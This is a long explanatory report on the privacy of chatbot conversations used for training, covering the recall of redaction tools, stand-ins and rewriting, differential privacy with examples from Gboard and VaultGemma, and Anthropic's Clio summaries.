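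All of these scores are far below 96%, partly because SPY labels only details about the person who wrote the question. If a nurse asked about a patient, Joan Petrie, a tool that masked the patient's name would get a lower precision score. Low precision on SPY is therefore not very worrying. The recall figures are more worrying, because they suggest that the tool misses a fifth or more of even this narrow set of details.

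### Why high recall still leaves many chats exposed

Document scores matter most to the people in a chat, since one missed name can be enough to identify someone. If a chat contains $n$ identifiers and a tool finds each with probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one is

$$P(\text{at least one left}) = 1 - r^n$$

A tool with 98% recall would leave at least one identifier in about a third of chats that contain 20 of them ($1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$). To reduce this to one chat in a hundred, the tool would need a recall of about 99.95%.

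| Identifiers in the chat | Recall 95% | Recall 98% | Recall 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 33% | 2% |
| 50 | 92% | 64% | 5% |

Most chats probably contain far fewer than 20 identifiers, but a pasted letter, contract or email thread can easily reach that number. Even at five identifiers per chat, a dataset of ten million chats would contain 50 million, and a tool with 98% recall would miss a million of them.

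Misses are not really independent, because a tool that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it every time. This concentrates the failures in fewer chats. Beskorovainyi's results can be used to check how much this matters. He tested five existing tools on synthetic contracts, letters and medical summaries. The British documents contained about 26 relevant details each.

GLiNER Guard found 95.4% of the identity and account numbers in these documents, and 88.9% of the names, addresses and organisations. If its misses were independent, 88% of documents would have had at least one detail that was not fully masked, compared with the 83.5% measured. For Privacy Filter, the same calculation gives 94%, compared with 96.8% measured. Assuming that misses are independent therefore gives a decent estimate, at least for documents like these.

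Many of those failures were partial, such as an address with the postcode masked and the town still visible. Beskorovainyi also counted only the documents in which a complete detail remained, which were 58.3% of documents with GLiNER Guard, 61.1% with Presidio and 81.1% with Privacy Filter. Privacy Filter has no category for organisations, and its figure drops to 33.0% when they are excluded. That lower figure is only partly reassuring for Joan Petrie, because her employer is one of the details that could identify her.

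Beskorovainyi's own tool left a complete personal detail in only 0.2% of the British documents. However, he had developed it on six earlier sets from the same document generator, and he hasn't tested it on real documents.

### Police reports and sensitive details

California requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision without seeing names or mentions of race, and most prosecutors' offices there use software to remove these details. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) collected police reports from across the United States. They ran several tools on 1,067 reports of the kind that prosecutors receive and counted a report as a failure if even one name remained.

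Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of the reports, and Presidio in 71.3%. GABRIEL, an OpenAI tool that the researchers ran with GPT-5.4, missed at least one in 22.8%. The researchers' own program, bc2, which gives GPT-4.1 detailed instructions for this task, missed at least one in 2.1%.

The researchers had improved bc2's instructions by studying its mistakes on these same reports, so its result probably overstates its accuracy. The comparison also slightly disadvantages Privacy Filter, which is designed to leave in the names of public people, because the test counted every name. Police officers appear in most reports, and the 66.6% combines their names with those of victims and witnesses. Even so, the ranking suggests that a large language model with good instructions can do much better than a small general-purpose filter.

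Exposing a diagnosis or a criminal record can do more harm than exposing a name. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) presents a synthetic benchmark in 25 languages, with each personal detail graded by sensitivity. The most sensitive group included health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth. On a sample of 1,000 records, Presidio found 7% of the details in this group, GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%.

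Presidio's score is so low largely because it has no rules for most of these details. Privacy Filter reached 57%, but much of that came from its broad category for account numbers, and it still did badly on details like religion. The language models did best but still missed about a quarter. The boundaries of the most sensitive group are also uncertain, because the human checkers often disagreed about how sensitive a detail was.

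The gap was similar for partial details (initials or the last four digits of a number). Presidio found 2% of them, GPT-4.1 found 78% and Claude found 84%.

### A test in which nothing got through

Yashwant and colleagues report that Presidio caught all 900 personal details in a set of 100 synthetic résumés. Two lighter combinations of a name tagger and pattern matching also caught them all. Pattern matching alone caught 88.9% and missed the name of the applicant's reference in every résumé.

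Cleaning the résumés was much easier than cleaning chats. The résumés were short and had the same layout, and only five different names appeared as references. The researchers had made a list of words that the tagger kept wrongly marking as names, such as the "jack" in "pallet jack". Most importantly, the software had the applicant's name in advance and searched for it.

A chatbot company could use that last method, because it usually knows its users' names from their accounts. It could remove the nurse's name very reliably, but it has no such record for Joan Petrie, who is in the same position as the references.

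### Disagreements about what to remove

Benchmarks also differ on what counts as personal. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel a popular benchmark. In five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, between 59% and 86% of the positive examples were labelled only in the original. For example, the original labels mark a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", although nothing in the sentence suggests a passport. Two other language models agreed with the new labels in about 70% of a sample of these disagreements. A developer might still prefer to remove the code, since it could be a passport number.

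People also disagree about what to redact. For *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) labelled 200 documents by hand and asked 85 people to redact some of them. The participants agreed with 89.4% of the labels for details that should always be removed, such as passwords, but with 47.7% of the labels for details whose sensitivity depends on the situation. No tool can match everyone's judgement on such details, so a company that says it removes "sensitive data" tells its users little unless it also lists what it looks for.

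Privacy Filter is probably weaker, but not useless, in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Uppala found that its F1 fell to about 0.03 or 0.04 on Ukrainian and Persian text, and concluded that developers should avoid it for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. But the test used encyclopedia-style sentences, in which many of the people are presumably public figures whom the tool is supposed to leave alone, so the scores may overstate its weakness. Even in languages that use the Latin alphabet, the tool's average F1 on this test was only 0.21. In OpenAI's own tests on synthetic personal data, recall was 0.89 in Russian and 0.86 in Arabic.

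Developers can best find out how well a tool works by testing and tuning it on their own chats. Training Privacy Filter on a tenth of SPY's examples raised its F1 on that benchmark from 0.545 to 0.962, partly because the tool learned the benchmark's unusual rules. Uppala found that an older, more conventional model could outperform the untuned Privacy Filter on another benchmark after training on about 500 labelled examples. However, someone has to read real chats to label them, before the personal details have been removed.

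### What removing too much costs

Masking anything doubtful can ruin the data. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 maths tutoring sessions that a tutoring company had redacted with Presidio and its own rules. Of the 4,648 messages with redactions, 65% had lost something that wasn't personal. In one message, the decimals in the answer to 9351 ÷ 7 had been redacted as a driver's licence number.

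The researchers couldn't see the original text, so they had a language model infer from the context what each mask had probably covered, and they checked samples of its work. The same process found 159 messages with names that the software had missed. Capital letters and punctuation seemed to affect whether it detected a name. In examples based on these failures, Presidio found the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia", and many people type to chatbots entirely in lower case.

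Zhou and colleagues then filled the gaps with invented details and tested other tools on the result. Presidio found 75% of the personal details, but only 25% of what it flagged was personal. Claude 4.5 Opus found a similar share, 73%, but 91% of what it flagged was personal, so it did far less damage to the maths.

A chatbot trained on the over-redacted sessions might learn to produce sums with missing numbers, but Zhou and colleagues did not train one to test this. In *Anonymous-by-Construction*, Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito (2026) did measure an effect on training, using a simpler task. They cleaned customer-service conversations in several ways, then trained a small model on the cleaned versions to predict the emotional tone of each original conversation, scored from −1 to 1.

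| Method | Share of personal details removed | Average error in predicted tone |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 56% | 0.030 |
| Deleting improbable words | 98% | 0.417 |
| Replacing improbable words | 98% | 0.055 |
| Stand-ins written by GPT-OSS-20B | 99% | 0.029 |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison, because both methods target words to which a language model assigns low probability in context. Deleting these words made the text almost useless for this task, and replacing them with other words restored most of the lost usefulness. Presidio's low error is less impressive because it left nearly half of the personal details in place.

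Tone seldom depends on anyone's name, so the experiment is weak evidence about training a chatbot to write letters or answer medical questions. *Redakto* (2026) tests a redaction tool for text that people send to chatbots and reports that most redacted texts lost little of their usefulness.

### Masks and stand-ins

The crudest form of masking replaces every identifier with the same word, such as "redacted". In a letter about Joan Petrie and her sister, both names would become "redacted", and readers couldn't tell the two women apart. Numbered labels such as "Person 1" and "Person 2" avoid this if the software applies them consistently. Software built by Yashwant and colleagues gives a man one number when his full name appears and another when only his first name does, so he appears to be two people.

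Replacing personal details with invented ones keeps the text natural, so a chatbot fine-tuned on it learns to write ordinary letters. If names are masked instead, the chatbot may learn to write "Person 1" where a name belongs. Joan Petrie could become Ellen Marsh, with a different phone number, in both the nurse's message and the chatbot's letter. Every copy has to be replaced, because changing only some of them might even increase memorisation.

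Jathanna compared the two approaches with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. Stand-ins scored 94.85% and masks 81.59%. The measure favours stand-ins because one name resembles another more than it resembles a label in brackets, so the gap may exaggerate their practical benefit.

Replacing real names with invented ones can also hide a tool's mistakes. If the tool masks nine names and misses the tenth, the remaining name is obviously real. If it replaces the nine with invented names instead, a reader cannot easily tell which of the ten is real. This helps against a curious reviewer, but a model trained on the text can still memorise the tenth name.

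The main danger with stand-ins is that they can make the text false. Albanese and colleagues told their model to replace every number, including dates and codes. That does little harm when the task is to predict a customer's mood, but in a conversation about epilepsy medication it would change the doses, and a chatbot trained on the result could learn to recommend the wrong ones. Stand-ins for training data need to replace only the numbers that identify somebody.

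### Rewriting the text

Masking or replacing identifiers one at a time can leave clues that reveal something only in combination. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and are now 25. A tool that removes one of the two ages has a recall of 50%, but anyone who knows when the iPhone came out can still work out the writer's age. Staab, Vero and colleagues propose judging a method by what an attacker can infer from the anonymised text.

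Their own method uses two language models in turn. The first reads the text and tries to infer things such as the writer's age, location and occupation, explaining which clues it used. The second uses these guesses to make the relevant passages vaguer. The process repeats on the new version until the first model can no longer infer anything or a fixed number of rounds is reached.

On Reddit comments, the attacker's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 45.3% after three rounds, so it could still infer nearly half of the attributes. A stronger model, or one with web search, might infer more. The rewritten comments revealed less than those cleaned with Microsoft's commercial redaction service, and 50 people who compared the results preferred the rewritten ones.

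In the nurse's letter, the first round might identify the sawmill in Harlow Bend, and the second model could change it to "a factory in a small town". The epilepsy would have to stay, because a chatbot would learn little about writing referral letters from one about "a patient with a health problem". Rewriting works well when the revealing details are incidental to the task, but much less well when they are the reason for the conversation.

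It also needs several calls to a large model for each chat, and any of them could change text that should have stayed the same. Walia and colleagues guard against this in bc2 by comparing the text before and after. If more than a tenth of the characters differ, apart from the intended redactions, the program rejects the result and tries again. A developer that wants the text rewritten can't use such a strict check.

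### Dropping whole chats

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by discarding any chat that seems to contain personal data. This is safer than redaction because a single detection is enough. Redaction fails if the tool misses any of a chat's identifiers, whereas dropping fails only if it misses all of them. Under the same assumption of independence as before, the chance of that is

$$P(\text{chat kept by mistake}) = (1-r)^n$$

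Discarding every text in which a tool finds an identifier fails only when the tool misses all the identifiers in a text, whereas redaction fails when it misses any of them. A poor tool that finds only half of all identifiers would miss all five in a chat about 3% of the time. A good tool would almost never miss all 20 in a long letter, but redacting that letter would fail a third of the time. For a chat with one identifier, the two approaches are equally likely to fail.

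Dropping every flagged chat can discard most of the data, including many harmless chats. Detectors flagged an identifier in over 70% of the WildChat sample that Mireshghallah and colleagues studied. To keep false alarms rare, Hsu and Berlin set their detector's thresholds using 100,000 real WildChat conversations. The detector looks only for structured identifiers such as phone and account numbers, so it would catch Joan Petrie's phone number but not her name.

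The loss is also uneven across topics. Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 51% of health conversations, against 35% of all conversations. If a developer dropped every conversation with personal data, health's share of the data would fall by about a quarter. The remaining health conversations would mostly be general questions, such as what causes epilepsy. The developer would lose the ones in which people described their own symptoms or asked how to help a relative, where good answers matter most. If it removed all health conversations instead, it would lose the general questions too.

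Dropping is most useful for chats full of identifiers, so a developer could drop chats in which the tool finds more than, say, ten identifiers and redact the rest. This would remove the long documents that redaction handles worst, while keeping most conversations in which somebody mentions one name and a diagnosis.

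## Training with a mathematical limit on each person's influence

Redaction tools protect Joan Petrie, the patient in the nurse's letter, only if they recognise the details that identify her. Differential privacy instead limits how much one chat, or one person's chats, can change the trained model, whatever the text contains. This makes the model less accurate. The developer also has to decide what counts as one unit of data, and a person's secret may be spread across several units.

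### The definition

Let $D$ be a set of training data and $D'$ the same set with one unit added or removed. A training method $M$ is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The method must be randomised, and $\Pr$ is the probability over that randomness. $S$ can be any outcome, such as a model that completes "Joan Petrie, telephone" with the right digits. The probability of that outcome with the unit in the data can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its probability without the unit, plus a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means a stronger guarantee.

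The allowance δ has to be tiny, because a program that picked one of $n$ people at random and published all their chats would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ of about $1/n$. Developers therefore usually set δ well below $1/n$, as *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

Suppose one chat contains a random four-digit code. An attacker who queries a model trained without that chat has a 0.01% chance of guessing the code. If the developer adds the chat and trains with ε = 2 and δ = 0, the chance rises to at most $e^2 \times 0.01\%$, or about 0.07%. This limit holds for any attack, including those not yet invented.

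The same ε protects some secrets much better than others. The last column of the table is for an attacker who starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the chat was in the training data.

| ε | Highest chance of guessing a four-digit code | Highest chance of guessing a seven-digit phone number | Highest confidence that the chat was in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 1 in 3.7 million | 73% |
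| 2 | 0.07% | 1 in 1.4 million | 88% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 1 in 67,000 | 99.3% |
| 10 | No limit | 1 in 454 | 99.995% |

In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu describes ε = 10 as a reasonable guarantee and ε = 1 as a strong one. At ε = 10, Joan Petrie's phone number looks fairly safe only if an attacker has to guess most of its digits. If every number in Harlow Bend starts with 555 and the attacker knows this, only four digits are left to guess, and the guarantee no longer puts any useful limit on the attacker's chance of success. The guarantee describes the worst case, and a real attack would usually do much worse than it allows.

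Nothing anyone does to the finished model can weaken the guarantee, as long as they don't use the original chats. Further training could still make a privately trained model reveal more of what it has memorised, as Zhang and Mireshghallah saw with ordinary models, but only up to the limit. The same limit applies to someone who downloads the model and trains away its refusals.

Reusing the data weakens the privacy guarantee, because the ε values add up. Five models trained on the same chats at ε = 2 each could together reach ε = 10. Anthropic could train many models on the same chats during its five-year retention period.

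### How private training works

In ordinary training, the program repeatedly takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight to predict the examples better. The usual private version is called DP-SGD, for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It works like this:

1. The program picks the units for the batch at random.
2. It computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each unit.
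3. It clips each gradient, which means that it shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$ to that length.
4. It adds the clipped gradients together, then adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma C$.
5. It divides the result by the batch size $B$ and adjusts the weights.
6. A calculation called privacy accounting works out the total ε and δ over all the steps. The developer normally chooses $\sigma$ in advance to meet a target.

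Steps 2 to 5 give the noisy gradient

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Clipping has to come before the noise because, without it, a single strange chat could have a gradient so large that no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it. Choosing units at random for each step also helps, because an attacker can't tell which steps used a particular chat.

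Clipping and noise affect rare facts most. If Joan Petrie's number appears in one chat, that chat can move the total by at most $C$, which is about the size of the noise on a single weight. If 10,000 chats in the batch all show how to open a formal letter, their gradients add up to something clearly larger than the noise. Because the method treats all rare facts the same way, it also makes it harder for the model to learn useful ones, such as the right dose of an unusual drug.

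Large batches help because the developer adds the noise once per batch and then divides it by $B$. Google's VaultGemma, a model with about a billion weights, used $\sigma$ = 0.61. The noise across $d$ weights has a typical length of $\sigma C \sqrt{d}$, which for VaultGemma is about 19,000 times $C$. A batch of 500 examples could contribute at most 500 times $C$, even if every gradient pointed the same way. This comparison is crude, because random noise partly cancels out over many steps, but it explains why Google used batches of about 518,000 examples and why Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, warn that the noise becomes a bigger problem as models grow.

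In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, to measure how well it learned rare facts. Training made 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model could recall facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to recall it. At ε = 13 or below, the model didn't learn even the facts that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total.

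These thresholds probably overstate the problem for a chatbot company. The invented facts seem to have been the only training data, which would mean fewer than 600 examples per pass, and differential privacy works badly on such small datasets. A company with millions of chats could use far larger batches, so the same ε would reduce its model's performance much less.

In their larger, more realistic experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. Another model then checked each claim against the original article. For articles about AI, most of them on things that didn't exist when GPT-J was first trained, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Before fine-tuning, GPT-J scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 gave no measurable improvement on these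 topics. Accuracy on science articles fell less, from 56.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 53.5% at ε = 8.

Ramesh and colleagues found that a privately trained model spreads its predictions over more words, so where another model would have written a fact, it may write something false instead of leaving the fact out. Developers want this when the fact is a phone number, but it is a real drawback when the model gives medical advice.

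### One chat or one person

The simplest unit for a chatbot company is a single chat. If the nurse has 50 chats in the data and each has a guarantee of ε = 1, removing all of them changes the dataset 50 times, and each change can multiply a probability by $e$. Her guarantee as a person is therefore ε = 50. Since $e^{50}$ is about 5 × 10²¹, this sets no limit on guessing even a 16-digit card number. The allowance grows too, from δ to

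$$\delta \cdot \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

for $k$ chats.

A guarantee for each chat still protects a secret that appears in only one chat. If the nurse pasted Joan Petrie's letter into a single chat, the guarantee for the letter still has an ε of 1, however many other chats the nurse has. The guarantee is weaker for facts that appear in many of her chats, such as her own illness or the name of her hospital.

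This also means the heaviest users get the least protection. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) mentions chatbot conversations as an example of the problem, but uses the Enron emails. Half of the senders had two emails or fewer, while one had 5,049.

A user-level guarantee treats everything from one person as a single unit. Researchers have mainly tested two ways to provide it. The first caps the number of examples from each person, picks examples at random, and adds enough noise to hide everything one person could contribute. The second picks people at random, averages the gradients from several of each person's examples, and clips each person's average once.

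Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, compared the two methods on posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, using a model with 350 million parameters. They showed that earlier calculations had made the first method look much worse than it is. With a fixed δ, the general formula makes ε rise exponentially with the number of examples per person, but their analysis of this algorithm shows that the rise is nearly linear. Picking people still worked at least as well in every test on Stack Overflow. Both methods gave better results than the model without fine-tuning at every ε they tried from 1 to 64.

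For the first method, setting the cap at the median number of examples per person worked well. A higher cap requires more noise, mostly to protect a few very active people, and a lower one throws away too much text.

These experiments compare algorithms and don't establish privacy guarantees for real use. The privacy calculation assumes random sampling, but Charles and colleagues shuffled the data instead, and they warn against quoting such figures for sensitive data. For a second dataset, of news articles, they also calculated the noise as if there were ten times as many publishers as there were.

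Chua and colleagues show how much quality a model can lose when this limit is applied to a small dataset. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails from about 18,000 senders and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each point (lower is better). Perplexity was 18.6 with ordinary fine-tuning. When they limited each sender's influence, it rose to 29.9 at ε = 8 and 34.0 at the stricter ε = 1. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users should lose less quality, because it could hide each person among many more people.

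A company that large could also train on only one chat from each user. A privacy guarantee for each chat would then cover the whole user, as *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) points out for datasets in general. The company would still have hundreds of millions of chats, but it would lose most of what its heaviest users wrote. It would also have to choose each user's chat once and never replace it.

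User-level guarantees conflict with another safeguard, cutting the link between chats and accounts, which OpenAI and Anthropic say they do. Once a company has cut that link, it can't tell which chats came from the same person, so it can't cap or group each person's chats. It would have to select the chats before cutting the link, or keep a random user number until training is over.

### Google's keyboard models

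Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses small language models to suggest the next word and rank possible words while someone types. Google trains them with federated learning, which keeps the typed text on the phone. A server sends the current model to thousands of phones. Each phone trains it on its user's text and sends back only the changes to the weights, and the server combines these changes into a new model.

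Federated learning alone doesn't stop a model from memorising what people type, so Google also limits the size of the model update from each phone (clipping) and adds noise to the sum of the updates. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe more than twenty models that Google trained and released this way. Each round of training used at least 6,500 phones.

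Phones can take part only while they are charging and on a suitable connection, so the server can't pick them at random. Google therefore uses a variant of private training that doesn't need random selection. It adds noise that is correlated across rounds and makes each phone wait between two and six days before taking part again.

For seven models that rank candidate words, ε ranged from 5.13 for Russian to 9.56 for European Portuguese, with δ at 10⁻¹⁰. Xu and colleagues give the guarantees for next-word models on a different scale, but a standard conversion gives an ε of roughly 5 to 15 with the same δ. European Portuguese has the weakest guarantee in both groups, mainly because only about 830,000 phones were available.

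The loss of quality was negligible. In live tests of next-word models for US English, Indian English and Brazilian Portuguese, users picked suggestions about as often as with earlier neural models trained without differential privacy, with differences from −0.4% to +0.2%. The comparison slightly understates how much differential privacy reduces quality, because the new models also benefited from pretraining on public web text.

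The limit applies to each phone, so a person with two phones gets a weaker guarantee. These models are also tiny, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, and predicting the next word of a text message takes far less knowledge than answering a medical question. A chatbot company would gain less from federated learning, because the conversations already pass through its own servers. It could still clip each user's contribution, which is close to what worked best for Charles and colleagues in a data centre.

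### VaultGemma

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that it trained with differential privacy from the start. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives the model's privacy guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles that it had used for its Gemma 2 models.

The low ε applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is much less than a person's data. The developers cut long documents into several sequences and included some documents up to seven times, counting each copy as a separate unit. A short document with seven copies could therefore have an ε of 14. The δ is also high. Developers usually set δ well below one divided by the number of sequences. Here, thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so the δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ is slightly above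 that level.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee greatly reduced its performance. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B and 6.0 for the largest GPT-2, released in 2019. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, it scored 39.1, below the same GPT-2's 47.9. Its developers describe it as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

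Some of the gap comes from Gemma 3's newer design and training. Ramesh and colleagues also compared VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data. When the two models wrote about scientific topics, 50.3% of Gemma 2 2B's claims were correct, compared with 39.5% of VaultGemma's. Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters, so the comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of privacy, but one would expect this kind of loss from a method that suppresses rare facts.

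The developers then tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near copies, while every ordinary Gemma model they tested produced some. The test counts matching text, so it could miss the loose retellings that Barbero and colleagues found in other models.

| System | Unit | ε | Parameters | Quality |
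|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, ranking candidate words | One phone | 5.1 to 9.6 | Up to 6.4 million | Users corrected 0.7% to 2.0% fewer words than with earlier models |
| Gboard, next word | One phone | Roughly 5 to 15, converted | Mostly 2.4 to 4.4 million | About equal to neural models without privacy |
| VaultGemma | 1,024 tokens | 2 | 1 billion | About level with ordinary models from 2019 or 2020 |

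A lower ε in the table doesn't necessarily mean better protection, because the guarantees cover different amounts of data. A guarantee of ε = 8 for everything on a phone can protect its owner better than a guarantee of ε = 2 for each page they have written.

### From these cases to chatbots

Neither Google project trained on conversations with a chatbot, but more recent work is moving closer to that. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies private fine-tuning to a model that completes programmers' code. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) extends the guarantee to training with rewards, but it covers each prompt rather than each person, so it would be weaker for someone who wrote many prompts. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha, McKenna and colleagues presented the software behind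 VaultGemma as a tool for companies that fine-tune models on their own data. They say it proves that differential privacy works "at production scale", which is an overstatement for a model with a billion parameters.

A chatbot company promising differential privacy would need to publish ε, δ and the unit of privacy, and say which training stages the promise covers. Meta's pipeline for its AI characters used the same conversations for a reward model, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A phone number could still get into the model at another stage if only the fine-tuning were private. If all three stages were private, their ε values would be added together.

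### Secrets that don't fit inside a unit

The most serious objection to limiting each person's influence comes from Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* They imagine that Alice texts Bob about her divorce and Bob then tells Charlie. A user-level guarantee for Alice limits the effect of everything she wrote, but Bob's messages contain the same secret. Treating whole conversations as Alice's data would cover what Bob wrote to her but not what he wrote to Charlie.

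Joan Petrie is less protected than Alice because she has no chats of her own. The nurse's guarantee protects her as long as only the nurse writes about her. If a doctor, a colleague from the sawmill and her sister also mention her epilepsy to the chatbot, that fact is in four people's data, and a guarantee of ε = 1 per user weakens to ε = 4 for that fact.

Brown and colleagues add that a secret doesn't become less private because many people know it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a huge leak of financial documents, for about a year before publishing. A user-level guarantee would have given their secret almost no protection, because so many people were discussing it. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models on text that people meant to be public, which would rule out chats.

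One response is to count each message towards everyone involved in it. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) does this for emails, counting each one towards the sender and all the recipients. The researchers then select a set of emails in which nobody appears more than $k$ times and train privately on those. Someone studying the model would learn nearly the same thing even if every email a given person sent or received had said something else.

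The developer has to discard a lot of data, because each message it keeps counts towards the limit of everyone attached to that message. The researchers tested this on about 1.7 million abstracts of scientific papers, attaching each to all its authors. With a limit of two papers per author, their method kept about 370,000 abstracts, and with a limit of three, about 476,000. An exact calculation, feasible only for fairly small problems, found barely 1% more abstracts that could be kept. The selection also favoured papers with few authors, and this bias hurt the model about as much as cutting ε by 30% or more.

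*Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) offers a way to spread the selection over many computers, so dataset size may not be the main obstacle. It is harder to identify the people each chat concerns. An email lists its recipients, but the nurse's letter has no field naming Joan Petrie as a person it concerns. The developer would need software to find her name and recognise that "Mrs Petrie" in another chat is the same woman, and this software would be prone to the same mistakes as redaction tools. It would also miss that Bob's message to Charlie concerns Alice, unless it worked out that "she's getting a divorce" refers to her.

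A better reply is that the guarantee weakens gradually as more people mention the same detail. If four people mentioned a four-digit code and training used ε = 1 for each person, an attacker would still have at most a 0.55% chance of guessing it. Many details that matter to someone like Joan Petrie, such as her phone number, will appear in only a few people's chats. The objection is much stronger for a company secret or a scandal that a whole town is discussing, where differential privacy offers very little protection.

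Brown and colleagues accept that private training is better for users than ordinary training, and that models usually leak less than the mathematical limit allows. They object mainly to the word "guarantee", and they are right to. A company that told users their secrets were safe at ε = 2 would be claiming more than it had proved. It could truthfully say that a user's decision to contribute their own chats makes little difference to what the model reveals.

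### Storage, staff and inference

The training program needs the original chats to compute gradients, so differential privacy does not stop an intruder from copying them, a contractor from reading them or a court from ordering the company to keep them. OpenAI's agents posted 53 images online, and training on those images with differential privacy would not have prevented the leak. Federated learning reduces this risk by leaving text on people's devices, but a chatbot that runs in a data centre has to receive each message to answer it.

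The guarantee also permits a model to learn general patterns and apply them to individuals. If a model learned from thousands of chats that sawmill workers often lose their hearing, someone who knew that Joan Petrie worked in a sawmill could infer that she may have hearing loss, even if no chat mentioned her. The guarantee does not limit what a model can work out from text it is given, such as the identity of the patient in a redacted letter.

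## Using summaries and synthetic conversations in place of the originals

Private training still uses the original chats. A developer can instead keep them out of the final model's training set and use summaries of what many people asked for, or synthetic conversations that resemble the real ones. In most versions of this approach, a model still has to read the originals first, so privacy depends largely on how much of their content ends up in the summaries or synthetic conversations.

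### How Clio summarises chats

Anthropic built Clio to find out what people use Claude for without having staff read their conversations. It now calls the system Anthropic Insights. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe it, the system works like this:

1. A small model reads each chat and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Anthropic calls the answers facets. The prompt tells the model to leave out personal details.
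2. An embedding model and a standard algorithm called k-means group the chats whose answers are similar in meaning.
3. Clio drops any group with too few chats or too few different accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to leave out anything private.
5. A model acting as privacy auditor scores each description from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score below 3.

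A score of 3 means the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Harlow Bend has 900 inhabitants, so a description that names the town should fail.

For the nurse's letter, the answer in step 1 might be "improve the wording of a referral letter for a patient with epilepsy". Clio would group it with similar requests under a title such as "Edit medical referral letters". If the small model mistakenly included the sawmill in its answer, the group's description would probably still omit it, because the model in step 4 picks out what the chats have in common. This protects Joan Petrie well, but the developer learns only that health workers want help with referral letters, not what the nurse's draft looked like or whether Claude's version was better.

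Processing 100,000 chats cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so a company could afford to summarise many millions.

### Clio's accuracy and privacy tests

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 invented chats in 15 languages, each written to fit one of 20 broad topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On invented chats about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. This shows that Clio gets the share of chats on each topic broadly right, at least when each chat sticks to one subject. Staff also read 200 real chats and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long chats about several things, where the summaries left out some of the requests.

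The researchers tested privacy by having the auditing model score a sample of 5,000 chats at three stages. It found private information in about 10% of the raw chats, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the group descriptions.

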